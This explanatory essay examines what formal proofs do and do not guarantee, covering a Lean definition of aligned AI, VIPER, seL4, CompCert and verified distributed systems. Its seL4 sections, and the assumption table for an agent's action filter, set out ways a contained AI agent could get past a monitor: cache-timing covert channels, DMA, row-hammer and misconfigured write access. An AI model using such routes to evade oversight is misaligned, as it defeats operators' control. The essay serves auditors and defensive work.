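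The definition of aligned AI needs more changes. The smallest repair to the safety clause would be to replace "at least as good" with "strictly better", so that for every lottery with a risk of catastrophe there is something the AI likes more. This excludes the AI that likes catastrophe best, and the indifferent one. It still admits an AI that gives paradise 1, catastrophe 0.9 and an ordinary day 0. If paradise isn't available, that AI chooses catastrophe over an ordinary day. A better clause puts every catastrophic outcome below every other outcome:

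```lean
structure AlignedWith (isCatastrophic : X → Prop)
    (humanPrefs : Lottery X → Lottery X → Prop) where
  utilityFn : X → ℝ
  safety : ∀ x y, isCatastrophic x → ¬ isCatastrophic y → utilityFn x < utilityFn y
  deference : ∀ p q, (∀ r, humanPrefs q r → humanPrefs p r) →
    expectedUtility p utilityFn ≥ expectedUtility q utilityFn
```

The human preferences are now an input, and the deference clause runs in the intended direction. The AI's preferences come from its utility function, so they satisfy the four classical axioms without any further conditions. The three AIs from the two-outcome example, with people again valuing good at 1 and catastrophe at 0, give these results:

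| AI's utilities (good, catastrophe) | Li's safety clause | Li's deference clause | Repaired safety | Repaired deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (same as people) | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| 0, 1 (opposite) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| 0, 0 (indifferent) | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The repaired safety clause doesn't forbid every risk of catastrophe, and if the AI prefers some safe outcomes to others, no clause of this kind can. Suppose it prefers a good outcome to an ordinary one, and an ordinary one to catastrophe. The continuity axiom then implies that it prefers some gamble between the good outcome and catastrophe to getting the ordinary outcome for sure. *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* describes the axiom as ruling out gambles that are "infinitely better or worse than any others". If the good outcome has a utility of 1,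 the ordinary one 0.5 and catastrophe 0, the AI accepts any risk of catastrophe below 50% for a chance at the good outcome. If catastrophe has a utility of −1,000 instead, the limit is about 1 in 2,000. Both AIs pass the safety clause. An engineer who wants a firm limit, such as one in a million, has to impose it on the AI's choices separately, and the AI will then sometimes turn down the lottery with the highest expected utility.

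The deference clause has a different weakness, because real people don't always satisfy the four axioms. Li cites the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. An AI that maximises expected utility can share the first preference only if 0.11 u($1m) is more than 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0), and the second only if it is less. If people's preferences are otherwise transitive, the AI can satisfy the deference clause only by being indifferent in both choices.

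The definition would be impossible to satisfy if people preferred an even chance of catastrophe to a certain good outcome. The deference clause would then require the AI to value catastrophe at least as much as the good outcome, which the safety clause forbids. Every theorem about AIs aligned with those people would be vacuously true. Before relying on such a theorem, an auditor should ask which human preferences it assumes and ask for an example of an AI that provably meets both clauses.

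## Listing what the proof assumes about the machine

A theorem can match its public description and have real content, yet describe only a mathematical model. To apply it to a physical computer, an auditor needs to know what the proof assumes about that machine. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification fails at this step, because no proof can establish how a physical machine behaves.

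### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that programming is an exact science and that pure deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal every consequence of running it. Fetzer's "Program Verification: The Very Idea" disputed this. The logician Jon Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (September 1989) sets out the argument and the angry correspondence that followed.

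Fetzer distinguished two things that people call a program. One is an abstract object, like a formula, and reasoning about it from definitions can give certainty. The other is a physical thing inside a working computer, where it makes currents flow and screens change. People learn how physical things behave through observation, which never gives certainty, so a proof about the abstract program can't guarantee what the physical one will do. Fetzer concluded that trying to guarantee reliability this way was fruitless and could do a lot of harm.

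Three verification researchers, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that verification is a physical science that aims to predict accurately how running programs behave. They thought the gap between model and machine was tiny if the model went down to the level of logic gates. They wrote that denying any relation between a physical AND gate and the Boolean function "and" means denying that mathematical models of reality are ever useful. Barwise also pointed out that every branch of applied mathematics has the same gap, and thought that models of computers were better than most. But he found Fetzer clearer than his opponents about the difference between a model and the thing it describes, and he called confusing the two the Fallacy of Identification.

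The disagreement is easier to judge with the reasoning written out:

1. Anything that behaves as the model describes never does the forbidden thing.
2. This computer behaves as the model describes.
3. So this computer never does the forbidden thing.

A proof assistant can check the first statement. The second, the correspondence claim, rests on observation, so Fetzer was right that the conclusion can't have mathematical certainty. The proof is still useful, because without it someone would have to support the conclusion by watching the computer run on one input after another. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares such testing to test-driving a car that handles beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

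Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refuted the claim that it is impossible to prove that a real, running program meets a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes one step of logic. This works only because that specification, like the definition of `governed`, excludes nothing. Once a specification excludes some physical event, the proof needs a premise about the machine.

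Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Hoare apparently came close to that position. In a 1990 dispute on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, one of Fetzer's fiercest critics, Charlie Martin, said that Hoare had declared tests unnecessary for a proven program, and called this folly. Martin complained that everyone in the field already knew better, and he quoted warnings from books published in 1982 and 1985. Fetzer, writing from an account named Philosophy Dept (1990), answered in *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* that he had attacked only Hoare's position and had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which left the two men disagreeing about little except each other's manners.

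Barwise raised a harder problem that neither side had dwelt on, which is that a computer also has users and surroundings. Many failures happen because the designers didn't anticipate a situation or a way of using the program. He thought modelling the computer was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs, wishes and abilities. An AI agent poses the harder modelling problem, because it is a user of the software that is supposed to contain it.

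### What the VIPER proofs covered

VIPER was a 32-bit microprocessor from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of the British Ministry of Defence. Its designers intended it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants, and kept it simple so that people could reason about it. It had no interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work, and it halted when it detected an error. Promotional material claimed it was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms" to it.

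The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, worked on the upper levels in HOL, a proof assistant related to Isabelle. Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed the links between the levels one by one for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

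| Link | Work completed | Work missing |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions to "major states", the stages of carrying out an instruction | Cohn's proof, with over a million inference steps | Any treatment of arithmetic, which both descriptions represented by the same unexamined expression |
| From instructions to "blocks", such as the decoder and the arithmetic unit | Cohn's derivation of what the blocks do for each instruction | A proof that these results match the instruction-level description |
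| From blocks to gates | Simulation by the designers with more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case and that the whole arithmetic unit is correct |

Brock and Hunt concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER. They also found that the specification defined how the processor adds two 32-bit words but didn't connect those words to positive and negative whole numbers. A programmer therefore couldn't prove that an addition without an overflow signal gives the right sum.

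Cohn had already objected to the advertising. In May 1988, when the chip was on sale, the abstract of *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) called the second proof "partially completed". *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) then explained that logic applies neither to a designer's intention nor to a piece of silicon, so even a finished proof can only relate two descriptions, either of which may be wrong.

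Cohn ran into this problem with one of the designers' descriptions, which checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Luckily, the chips didn't have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers worked from different documents. But that also meant a correct description was weak evidence of a correct chip. Cohn also swapped the names of two wires when translating a diagram into logic, derived plausible results from the faulty version, and noticed the mistake only late in the proof, during an unsystematic inspection.

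The specification also did not cover processor resets or memory timeouts, and Cohn's derivations assumed that neither occurred. These assumptions were reasonable and appeared in the formal statements, but a brochure could easily omit them. Cohn wanted anyone who called a device "verified" to state the levels of description, the features left out and the conditions assumed.

John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that Fetzer was right that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device such as a chip. But Fetzer's point excuses only part of the advertising, because the proofs between the four descriptions were left unfinished when they could have been completed.

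Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, reports that a defence minister expected the armed forces to receive critical equipment containing VIPER from the early 1990s. By May 1991 the ministry wasn't using VIPER in any safety-critical system. In Hansard (1991), another minister said that nobody had found an error in the design and that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but declined to say more because of legal proceedings. Charter Technologies, whose brochure Cohn had quoted, had sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of a proof was a misrepresentation. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge had to decide what "proof" means in a product description. Its liquidators appear in Hansard's *Charter Technologies liquidation*. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991) saw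 in the affair a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

### How seL4's proofs fit together

The developers of seL4 publish the kind of list that VIPER's customers lacked. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and decides which other programs may use which memory. In the rest of this section, "kernel" means this kind of program, not the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of verified code and leaves jobs such as running a network card to ordinary programs outside it. Suppose a company runs an AI agent in one compartment of a computer and a monitor in another, and relies on seL4 to stop the agent from altering the monitor.

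The security properties are at the top of the chain. The monitor needs integrity, which means that no program can change data without authorisation. Availability means that no program can interfere with another's access to resources, and confidentiality means that no program can learn another's data without authorisation. The abstract specification is the next layer down and describes what the kernel does in response to each request. The programmers' C code is below that, and the binary code that the processor runs is at the bottom.

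Refinement connects the levels. A detailed description refines an abstract one if every behaviour of the detailed one is a behaviour that the abstract one allows. For example, a specification might say that when a program asks for memory, the kernel gives it some free block. Code that always picks the first free block on a list refines this specification, whereas code that sometimes hands out a block already in use doesn't. In Lean, with `B` as the type of possible behaviours:

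```lean
def Refines {B : Type} (code spec : B → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ b, code b → spec b

theorem refines_trans {B : Type} (binary code spec : B → Prop)
    (h₁ : Refines binary code) (h₂ : Refines code spec) : Refines binary spec :=
  fun b h => h₂ b (h₁ b h)
```

The theorem lets researchers prove each link separately and join the results. It also carries many safety properties down the chain. If the specification allows only harmless behaviours and the binary refines it, then every behaviour of the binary is harmless. The definition has to count crashes and endless loops as behaviours, or a program that did nothing would refine every specification.

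Refinement does not always preserve confidentiality, because confidentiality depends on how different runs compare. Suppose the kernel gives a program an even-numbered block if another program's secret bit is 1 and an odd-numbered block if it is 0. The specification allows any free block, so this code refines it, but the block number reveals the secret. The seL4 researchers therefore proved a form of confidentiality that refinement preserves.

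The first complete proof, in 2009, connected the specification to the C code. It took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle for some 7,500 lines of C, and accounted for much of the twenty person-years already mentioned. The information-flow proof, finished in 2012, took another 3.5 person-years.

### The assumptions that remain

The original proof, reported in *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were all correct. Researchers have since removed the assumption about the compiler for certain processor architectures and compiler settings. An automatic tool proves that the compiled binary does what the C code does, so the proof would fail if a compiler bug changed what seL4 does. (An alternative is to verify the compiler itself, as was done for CompCert.) The tool relies on two automatic solvers, SONOLAR and Z3, which offer less assurance than Isabelle.

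The other assumptions are still on seL4's current list, *What the Proofs Assume*. One is that the assembly code, which is written directly as processor instructions, is correct. This code is about 340 lines long on Arm and handles kernel entry, kernel exit and direct control of the hardware. Programmers have reviewed it thoroughly by hand.

About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and prepare its memory. The researchers proved that every later step preserves the kernel's invariants. Their theorem starts after the boot code has finished, so it assumes the invariants hold at that point. If the boot code left two programs sharing memory that should be separate, the proof wouldn't apply. The researchers did prove an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification.

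The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its formal model predicts, so nobody can have tampered with it and it can't be overheating. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper about the fine print of security proofs, gives the example of row-hammer attacks, in which an attacker flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. The usual formal models of memory assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. A row-hammer attack can therefore let an attacker into the machine even though a theorem about such a model is still true.

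Processors also keep copies of recently used information. A cache holds the contents of memory, and a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds records of which physical location each program's addresses refer to. If the kernel withdraws a block of memory from the AI agent but an old record stays in the TLB, the agent could go on reading the block. The proof assumes that the assembly code clears such records when it should and that managing them has no other effect on the kernel.

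The kernel's own use of memory also depends on these translations, and the argument for it is partly informal. The researchers listed the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle did not require the list to be complete, and the researchers acknowledge that readers must trust that it is.

Some devices use direct memory access (DMA), which means they read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that these devices are absent or well behaved. If a faulty driver gives a network card the wrong address for incoming data, the card could overwrite the kernel, so anyone who uses such a device has to verify its driver as well. This assumption matters a great deal for AI because the graphics processors that run neural networks use DMA constantly. An archived version of the list, Trustworthy Systems'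 *The Proof*, described work to remove the assumption with hardware that checks each device's accesses, but the assumption is still on the current list.

The record since 2009 suggests that the list identifies where defects are likely. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and code that depended on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler. The developers stand to benefit from this result, but they also ran hundreds of tests on every change to the code, and those tests did find bugs elsewhere in the kernel.

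### Why timing is outside the confidentiality proof

Confidentiality has one more assumption: that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers know this to be false. The theorem has roughly this form, for a program B that shouldn't learn the secrets of a program A:

$$s \sim_B t \;\rightarrow\; \mathsf{step}(s) \sim_B \mathsf{step}(t)$$

Here s and t are two states of the computer, and s ∼_B t means that they agree on everything B can observe, though they may differ in A's secrets. If they still agree after each step, then B sees the same thing whatever the secrets are, so it can't learn them.

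The theorem covers only what B can observe in the model, which includes memory and registers but no clock or cache. Suppose A reads a large amount of memory if its secret bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. A's reading pushes B's data out of the shared cache. B then times a read of its own data, and a slow read means 1 while a fast read means 0. The two runs look identical to B in the model, so the theorem is true even though B has learned the bit. Two AI agents in separate compartments could pass messages this way without violating anything the researchers proved.

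Murray and van Oorschot note that almost all large information-flow proofs leave out timing in this way. Adding the cache to the model helps only if people know how the processor uses it. They describe a short piece of C that checks whether an index is within an array before reading that entry. Before January 2018, a researcher could have modelled the cache and proved that this code affects only the parts of the cache that its own variables can occupy. The Spectre attack then exploited the fact that many processors predict the outcome of such a check and start reading before the check finishes. A read outside the array can therefore leave traces in the cache even though the check rules it out.

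### Three ways to fall outside the theorem

A user can run seL4 in a configuration that nobody has verified. The proof covers the C code for particular combinations of processor and settings, and the available theorems differ between them. People have found defects in unverified configurations, including multicore operation, which lets the kernel use several processor cores at once. In the forum post *Which code is verified?*, Anna explained how to check whether the proof's input includes a given line. The build produces a file, `kernel_all.c_pp`, containing the C code after all the settings have taken effect. If changing the line leaves this file unchanged, the proof doesn't cover that line. A line that does affect the file may still be unverified, because the file also contains boot code and hardware functions whose behaviour the proof assumes.

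Users can also misconfigure a verified kernel. The integrity theorem requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other. If an engineer gives the AI agent write access to the monitor's memory, perhaps to speed up logging, seL4 will let the agent overwrite the monitor. Similarly, confidentiality holds only between domains that the kernel schedules separately, not between every pair of threads. To reduce such mistakes, the developers provide a language for describing who has access to what. In some configurations, a verified program then sets up the system to match that description at startup.

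The remaining possibility is a false assumption, and the information-flow proof had one. The team behind it had warned that the model might lack some part of a processor that the kernel never reads. If someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching between programs, one program could leave a message there for the next. Within a month of this warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the Arm platform the team had verified. The processor has a small piece of state called the exclusive monitor, which records whether a program has reserved a memory location. The kernel didn't clear it when switching programs, so one program could set it and another could detect that. The model omitted this state because the kernel never used it. In response, researchers searched for similar gaps with a much more detailed model of Arm instructions, which other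 researchers had tested against real processors.

Most readers couldn't have found this assumption by reading the theorem. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. An assumption is even harder to notice when it consists of something the model leaves out, because no line of the proof states it.

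### What a proof does to the system

Assumptions can also change how people use a system. Murray and van Oorschot call these changes side effects of the proof. Some are changes to the code, and others are restrictions on deployment. For example, seL4's information-flow theorem assumes that the kernel doesn't deliver interrupts from devices to programs, because interrupts can carry information between compartments. Drivers then have to keep checking each device for new events.

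Ruling out interrupts is sensible for someone who fears deliberate leaks. But a user who trusts their programs might want to use interrupts and only need to keep the programs' memory separate. The theorem doesn't apply to that user's system, because its condition fails. A version that allows interrupts and has a weaker guarantee is probably true, but nobody had proved one when Murray and van Oorschot wrote.

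They ask how far the changes that a proof requires overlap with the changes that stop real attacks. A change made for the proof may also stop attacks, or it may only make the proof easier. It may even create a weakness that the model can't represent. For example, the scheduler that seL4's researchers introduced to prevent leaks through stored data might leak information through timing. The proof can also describe something that nobody uses. Researchers who analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, added a message to make their proof work. Their theorem is about the longer protocol, so it was unclear what the theorem meant for users of the original.

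Murray and van Oorschot give examples of proofs that uncovered serious flaws. They don't conclude that the drawbacks of proofs outweigh the benefits, but they object that hardly anyone measures those drawbacks. A restriction has the same drawbacks whether or not the proof's other assumptions hold, so a user can give up speed and convenience for the proof and still not get the guarantee.

### Questions for an AI system's list

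Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by who can do something about them. Operators can enforce some, such as the assumption that interrupts are disabled. Others concern the hardware, and operators can only hope they are true. The rest are about what an attacker can do, and Murray and van Oorschot see a moral hazard in these because researchers can make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker. The following might be the list for the AI agent whose action filter, `gate`, runs in a separate compartment.

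| Assumption | Who can affect it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only operators can change the allowed list | Operators | The agent has write access to the settings file |
| Nothing but the processor writes to the filter's memory | Operators and device makers | A faulty driver misdirects a graphics processor |
| Memory keeps what programs store in it | Hardware makers | A row-hammer attack flips a bit in the allowed list |
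| The agent influences the outside world only through its actions | Nobody completely | The agent signals to another program by varying how long it works |

An auditor can put these questions to each entry:

- Could an observation show that it is false? "The hardware is secure" is too vague to check, but an engineer can make an inventory of every device that has access to the filter's memory.
- Where does the assumption appear? It may be a condition in the theorem, a sentence in the documentation, or only something that the model leaves out. In the last case someone who knows the hardware has to read the model.
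- Who has to keep it true, and have they been told? The engineer who speeds up the logging may never have seen the proof.
- What can the agent do that the attacker in the model can't? A capable agent can measure time, write its own programs and search for flaws in drivers. A list drawn up for accidental faults may be far too short for such an agent.
- Does the company actually run the configuration that the theorem describes, and what does that cost? If the required settings make the system slow, someone will be tempted to change them.
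- Which conclusions depend on it? In seL4, a timing channel undermines confidentiality but leaves integrity intact, so the agent might leak a secret and still be unable to alter the monitor. A misdirected device can overwrite the kernel, and then none of the theorems apply.

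## Examining the unverified code around the verified part

Even a fully verified program depends on other code to read its input, act on its output and compile it into machine code. seL4's developers found their remaining defects in such code. Other researchers have searched for bugs in verified compilers, distributed systems and cryptographic libraries, and their findings give an auditor a good idea of where to look.

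### CompCert's theorem and its conditions

A compiler bug can undo a proof about source code, because the processor runs the compiler's output and not the source. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers wrote most of it in Rocq, then called Coq, and proved it correct there. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes a version that took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, three quarters of them proof. Its theorem is

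$$\forall S,C,\;\forall B\notin\mathsf{Wrong},\quad \mathsf{Comp}(S)=\mathsf{OK}(C)\;\wedge\;S\Downarrow B\;\rightarrow\;C\Downarrow B$$

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and S ⇓ B means that running S produces behaviour B. A behaviour records whether the program stops or runs forever, along with its inputs and outputs in order, but not how long it takes. The set Wrong contains the behaviours in which a program does something that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

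The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour. A compiler that rejected every program, much like the filter `blockAll`, would therefore satisfy the theorem, and Leroy calls such a compiler verified but useless. If a programmer forgets to check the length of a message, as in Heartbleed, the program can have undefined behaviour, and the theorem then places no limit on what the compiled program does.

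Some of the compiler's algorithms are unverified but harmless. One of them decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers. An OCaml program assigns values to registers, and a small verified checker rejects the assignment if two values that the compiled program needs at the same time would share a register. A bug in the OCaml program can therefore stop compilation but can't produce wrong code.

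### The trusted base of CompCert

Leroy listed what users still have to trust: the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, the unverified stages at either end of the compiler, the tools that turn the Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself. Monniaux and Boulmé examined these in detail in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). They consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers hit a soundness bug in Coq by accident, so the other items deserve more attention.

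Coq's extractor turns the CompCert compiler into a runnable OCaml program by removing the proofs and translating the rest. Where the Coq code has types that OCaml can't express, the extractor inserts a command that makes OCaml accept the code without checking its type. A bug in the extractor could therefore corrupt memory as well as change results. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that made CompCert produce wrong code, but they say CompCert may be the only major project that uses it, so the extractor has had little testing elsewhere.

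**External functions.** CompCert calls some functions that programmers wrote directly in OCaml. Coq treats every function as a mathematical one, which always returns the same result for the same argument. OCaml functions don't have to behave like that, as this example from Monniaux and Boulmé demonstrates, with small changes:

```coq
From Coq Require Import Arith ExtrOcamlBasic.

Axiom next : unit -> nat.
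Extract Constant next =>
  "let calls = ref O in fun () -> calls := S !calls; !calls".

Definition same : bool := Nat.eqb (next tt) (next tt).

Theorem same_is_true : same = true.
Proof. unfold same. apply Nat.eqb_refl. Qed.
```

The axiom introduces a function `next` that takes a dummy argument, `tt`, and returns a natural number. The command after it specifies the OCaml code that the extractor uses for `next`. That code increments a counter at every call and returns the new value. The definition of `same` calls `next` twice with the same argument and tests whether the results are equal. In Coq, both calls give the same number, so the theorem proves that `same` is true. In the OCaml program, one call returns 1 and the other returns 2, so `same` is false.

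The axiom is consistent, since functions from `unit` to the natural numbers exist, and the proof is correct. An axiom listing would include `next` but not the OCaml code that implements it, so an auditor of extracted code has to read the extraction commands as well as the axioms.

CompCert's register allocator has a few variables that keep their values between calls, so it might return different results for the same input. This would do harm only if CompCert called it twice on the same input and relied on getting the same result. Monniaux and Boulmé think that unlikely, though they say it isn't obviously impossible.

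**Reading the source code.** CompCert's theorem starts from a structured representation of the program. To build it from the programmer's text, the compiler has to split the text into symbols, parse it and fill in types, and only parts of this process have proofs. One bug affected a program that declared an array `t` of three characters. Inside a function, a single line declared another array `t` of four characters and then an array `s` with the size of `t`. Under the C standard `s` should have had four characters, but CompCert gave it three. The theorem still held, but it applied to the misread program instead of the one the programmer had written.

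Joining two verified components can leave a gap between them if their proofs rely on different formal descriptions of C. Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, gave this as a reason not to compile seL4 with CompCert, a verified C compiler. The seL4 proofs use their own description of C in Isabelle, and nobody could be certain that it agreed with CompCert's.

**Producing assembly code.** The verified part of CompCert ends with a data structure that lists instructions, and unverified OCaml code prints each one as text for an assembler. For some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third, this code printed the numbers in the wrong order. In a version for another processor, it printed "and" for "nand", which reverses every bit of the result. Programs rarely use these instructions, so the bugs remained for a long time.

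Other entries in the list are shorthand for several instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", and unverified code expands them. One such expansion was wrong on four types of processor because the code incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same, and the compiler gave no warning.

The proofs also rely on a list of the registers that each expansion overwrites, and this list was incomplete for three types of processor. The omissions seem not to have given any user wrong code, because CompCert never kept lasting values in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them this way, proved it correct in Coq and shipped a compiler that broke programs.

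Monniaux and Boulmé found no reported bug in CompCert's verified parts. Most of the reported bugs were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions. They note that academics put much effort into removing axioms and the extractor from the trusted base, although nobody had traced a CompCert bug to either. Systematic tests of the printing code would help users more.

### Six CPU-years of random C programs

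Their findings agree with those of an earlier, much larger search. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presented Csmith, which writes random C programs. The test system compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the numbers they print at the end. A compiler whose result differs from the majority is probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

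CompCert was among them. Version 1.6 miscompiled this function:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is a signed integer, either 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the function comparing them should return 1, but the code CompCert generated returned 0, as if the comparison were unsigned and −1 were 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in the unverified code that prepared the program for the verified stages. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified part to cover conversions between number types.

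Two further bugs exposed a gap in the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, which can't go below −32,768. The description didn't include this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler rejected it, so no one got an incorrect program.

After the fixes, Yang and colleagues ran Csmith on the development version of CompCert for the equivalent of about six years on one processor and found no more wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, which optimise the program. They found none in CompCert's middle stages, which are verified. The absence of bugs there is strong evidence because the same method found 202 bugs in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers. The evidence is weaker for features that Csmith didn't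 generate at the time, including floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory allocation.

AbsInt, which sells CompCert, cites this study in *Formally verified compilation* as evidence that the unverified stages are robust too. The tests give some support for this, because they ran finished programs that had passed through an assembler and a linker. But all six miscompilation bugs like the one in `bar` were in unverified code. AbsInt also offers Valex, a tool that compares CompCert's assembly code with the final executable, which is a better reason to trust the assembling and linking steps.

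### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers, which have to stay consistent even when machines crash and messages get lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see the effects of a change can also see the change itself.

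The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. They read the code and specifications for doubtful assumptions, ran the servers with a tool that disturbed the network and the disk, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
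| Shim | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A shim is unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk or the operating system. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang, even though the main purpose of these systems is to keep working when something fails. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the researchers found no bugs in its shim.

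**Partial reads in Verdi.** Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, a network protocol that delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. A server reads newly arrived bytes by calling the operating system's `recv` function. Verdi's unverified shim assumed that a single call would always return a whole request. It often does, especially when requests are short and the network is fast, but if only the first half of a request has arrived, `recv` returns that half. The shim then tried to decode it, failed and crashed the server. The fix is to store incoming bytes until the request is complete. Verdi's proof covers only what happens once the server has a complete request, so it couldn't have revealed the mistake.

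**Duplicate packets in Chapar.** Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a simpler protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder packets. The researchers produced this sequence:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
3. The network delivers A's first update a second time to the server that client C uses.
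4. Client C reads "Reply" under `key-effect`, then reads `key` and gets "NA".

Client C sees the reply but not the request that caused it, which causal consistency forbids. Before applying an update, each server checks that it has already applied every update the new one depends on. A repeated old update passes this check, so the server applied it again and overwrote the newer value. The algorithm's designers had assumed a network that never repeats messages. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the model describes. That is correct, but UDP can repeat or lose packets. One lost packet could permanently hide an update, and later updates that depended on it, from a server's clients.

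One Verdi bug is hard to classify. When a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, the leading server crashed because the function collecting the missing entries ran out of stack memory. Coq had generated that function from verified code. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use, so Fonseca and colleagues attributed the bug to the environment that runs the code. Someone who counts the running program as "the verified code" would say that the verified code had a bug.

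**Specifications and tools.** IronFleet's servers carried out each request exactly once even if it arrived twice, but the specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the usual correctness condition doesn't include exactly-once execution. In Chapar, a test program for clients contained an assertion that repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it, so it could never fail.

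The worst tool bug resulted from two mistakes. IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit version of the automatic prover Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed immediately. Another tool read the first line of the verifier's output, which showed no errors, and ignored a later line showing the crash. It then reported that verification had succeeded and built the program, even if the program asserted something false. The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs was working correctly.

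Fonseca and colleagues caution that they examined only three prototypes, may have missed bugs, and concentrated on source code and specifications. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that companies use, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. By comparison, finding none in the verified protocols is impressive. A mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake, while a single mistake in a shim is enough to cause a bug.

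However, the 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 in the sample. Most of the others were in storage and management tools, and the verified prototypes had few such features. A company that verified only its protocol would remove some of its most difficult bugs but keep nearly all the others.

Shims around other kinds of verified software have similar faults. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, mentions bugs in the code that connects a verified file system, FSCQ, to the operating system. In one, the connecting code called the wrong verified function, which a proof about each function can't prevent.

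### A compression program and two cryptographic libraries

The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library whose main theorem is that decompression reverses compression. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs. It found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but it did find two bugs.

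Both bugs involve a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives a false size for the data inside. No theorems cover the code that reads these headers, and it requests as much memory as the header specifies. If the header gives a size of several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes. The largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, exposes a bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, which makes the total too large for a 64-bit number, so it wraps round to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and may read far more than that into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

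The theorem is still true, since it covers only files that the library itself compressed. The 106 million runs provide little evidence about the theorem because the fuzzers mainly checked for crashes and memory errors. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs.

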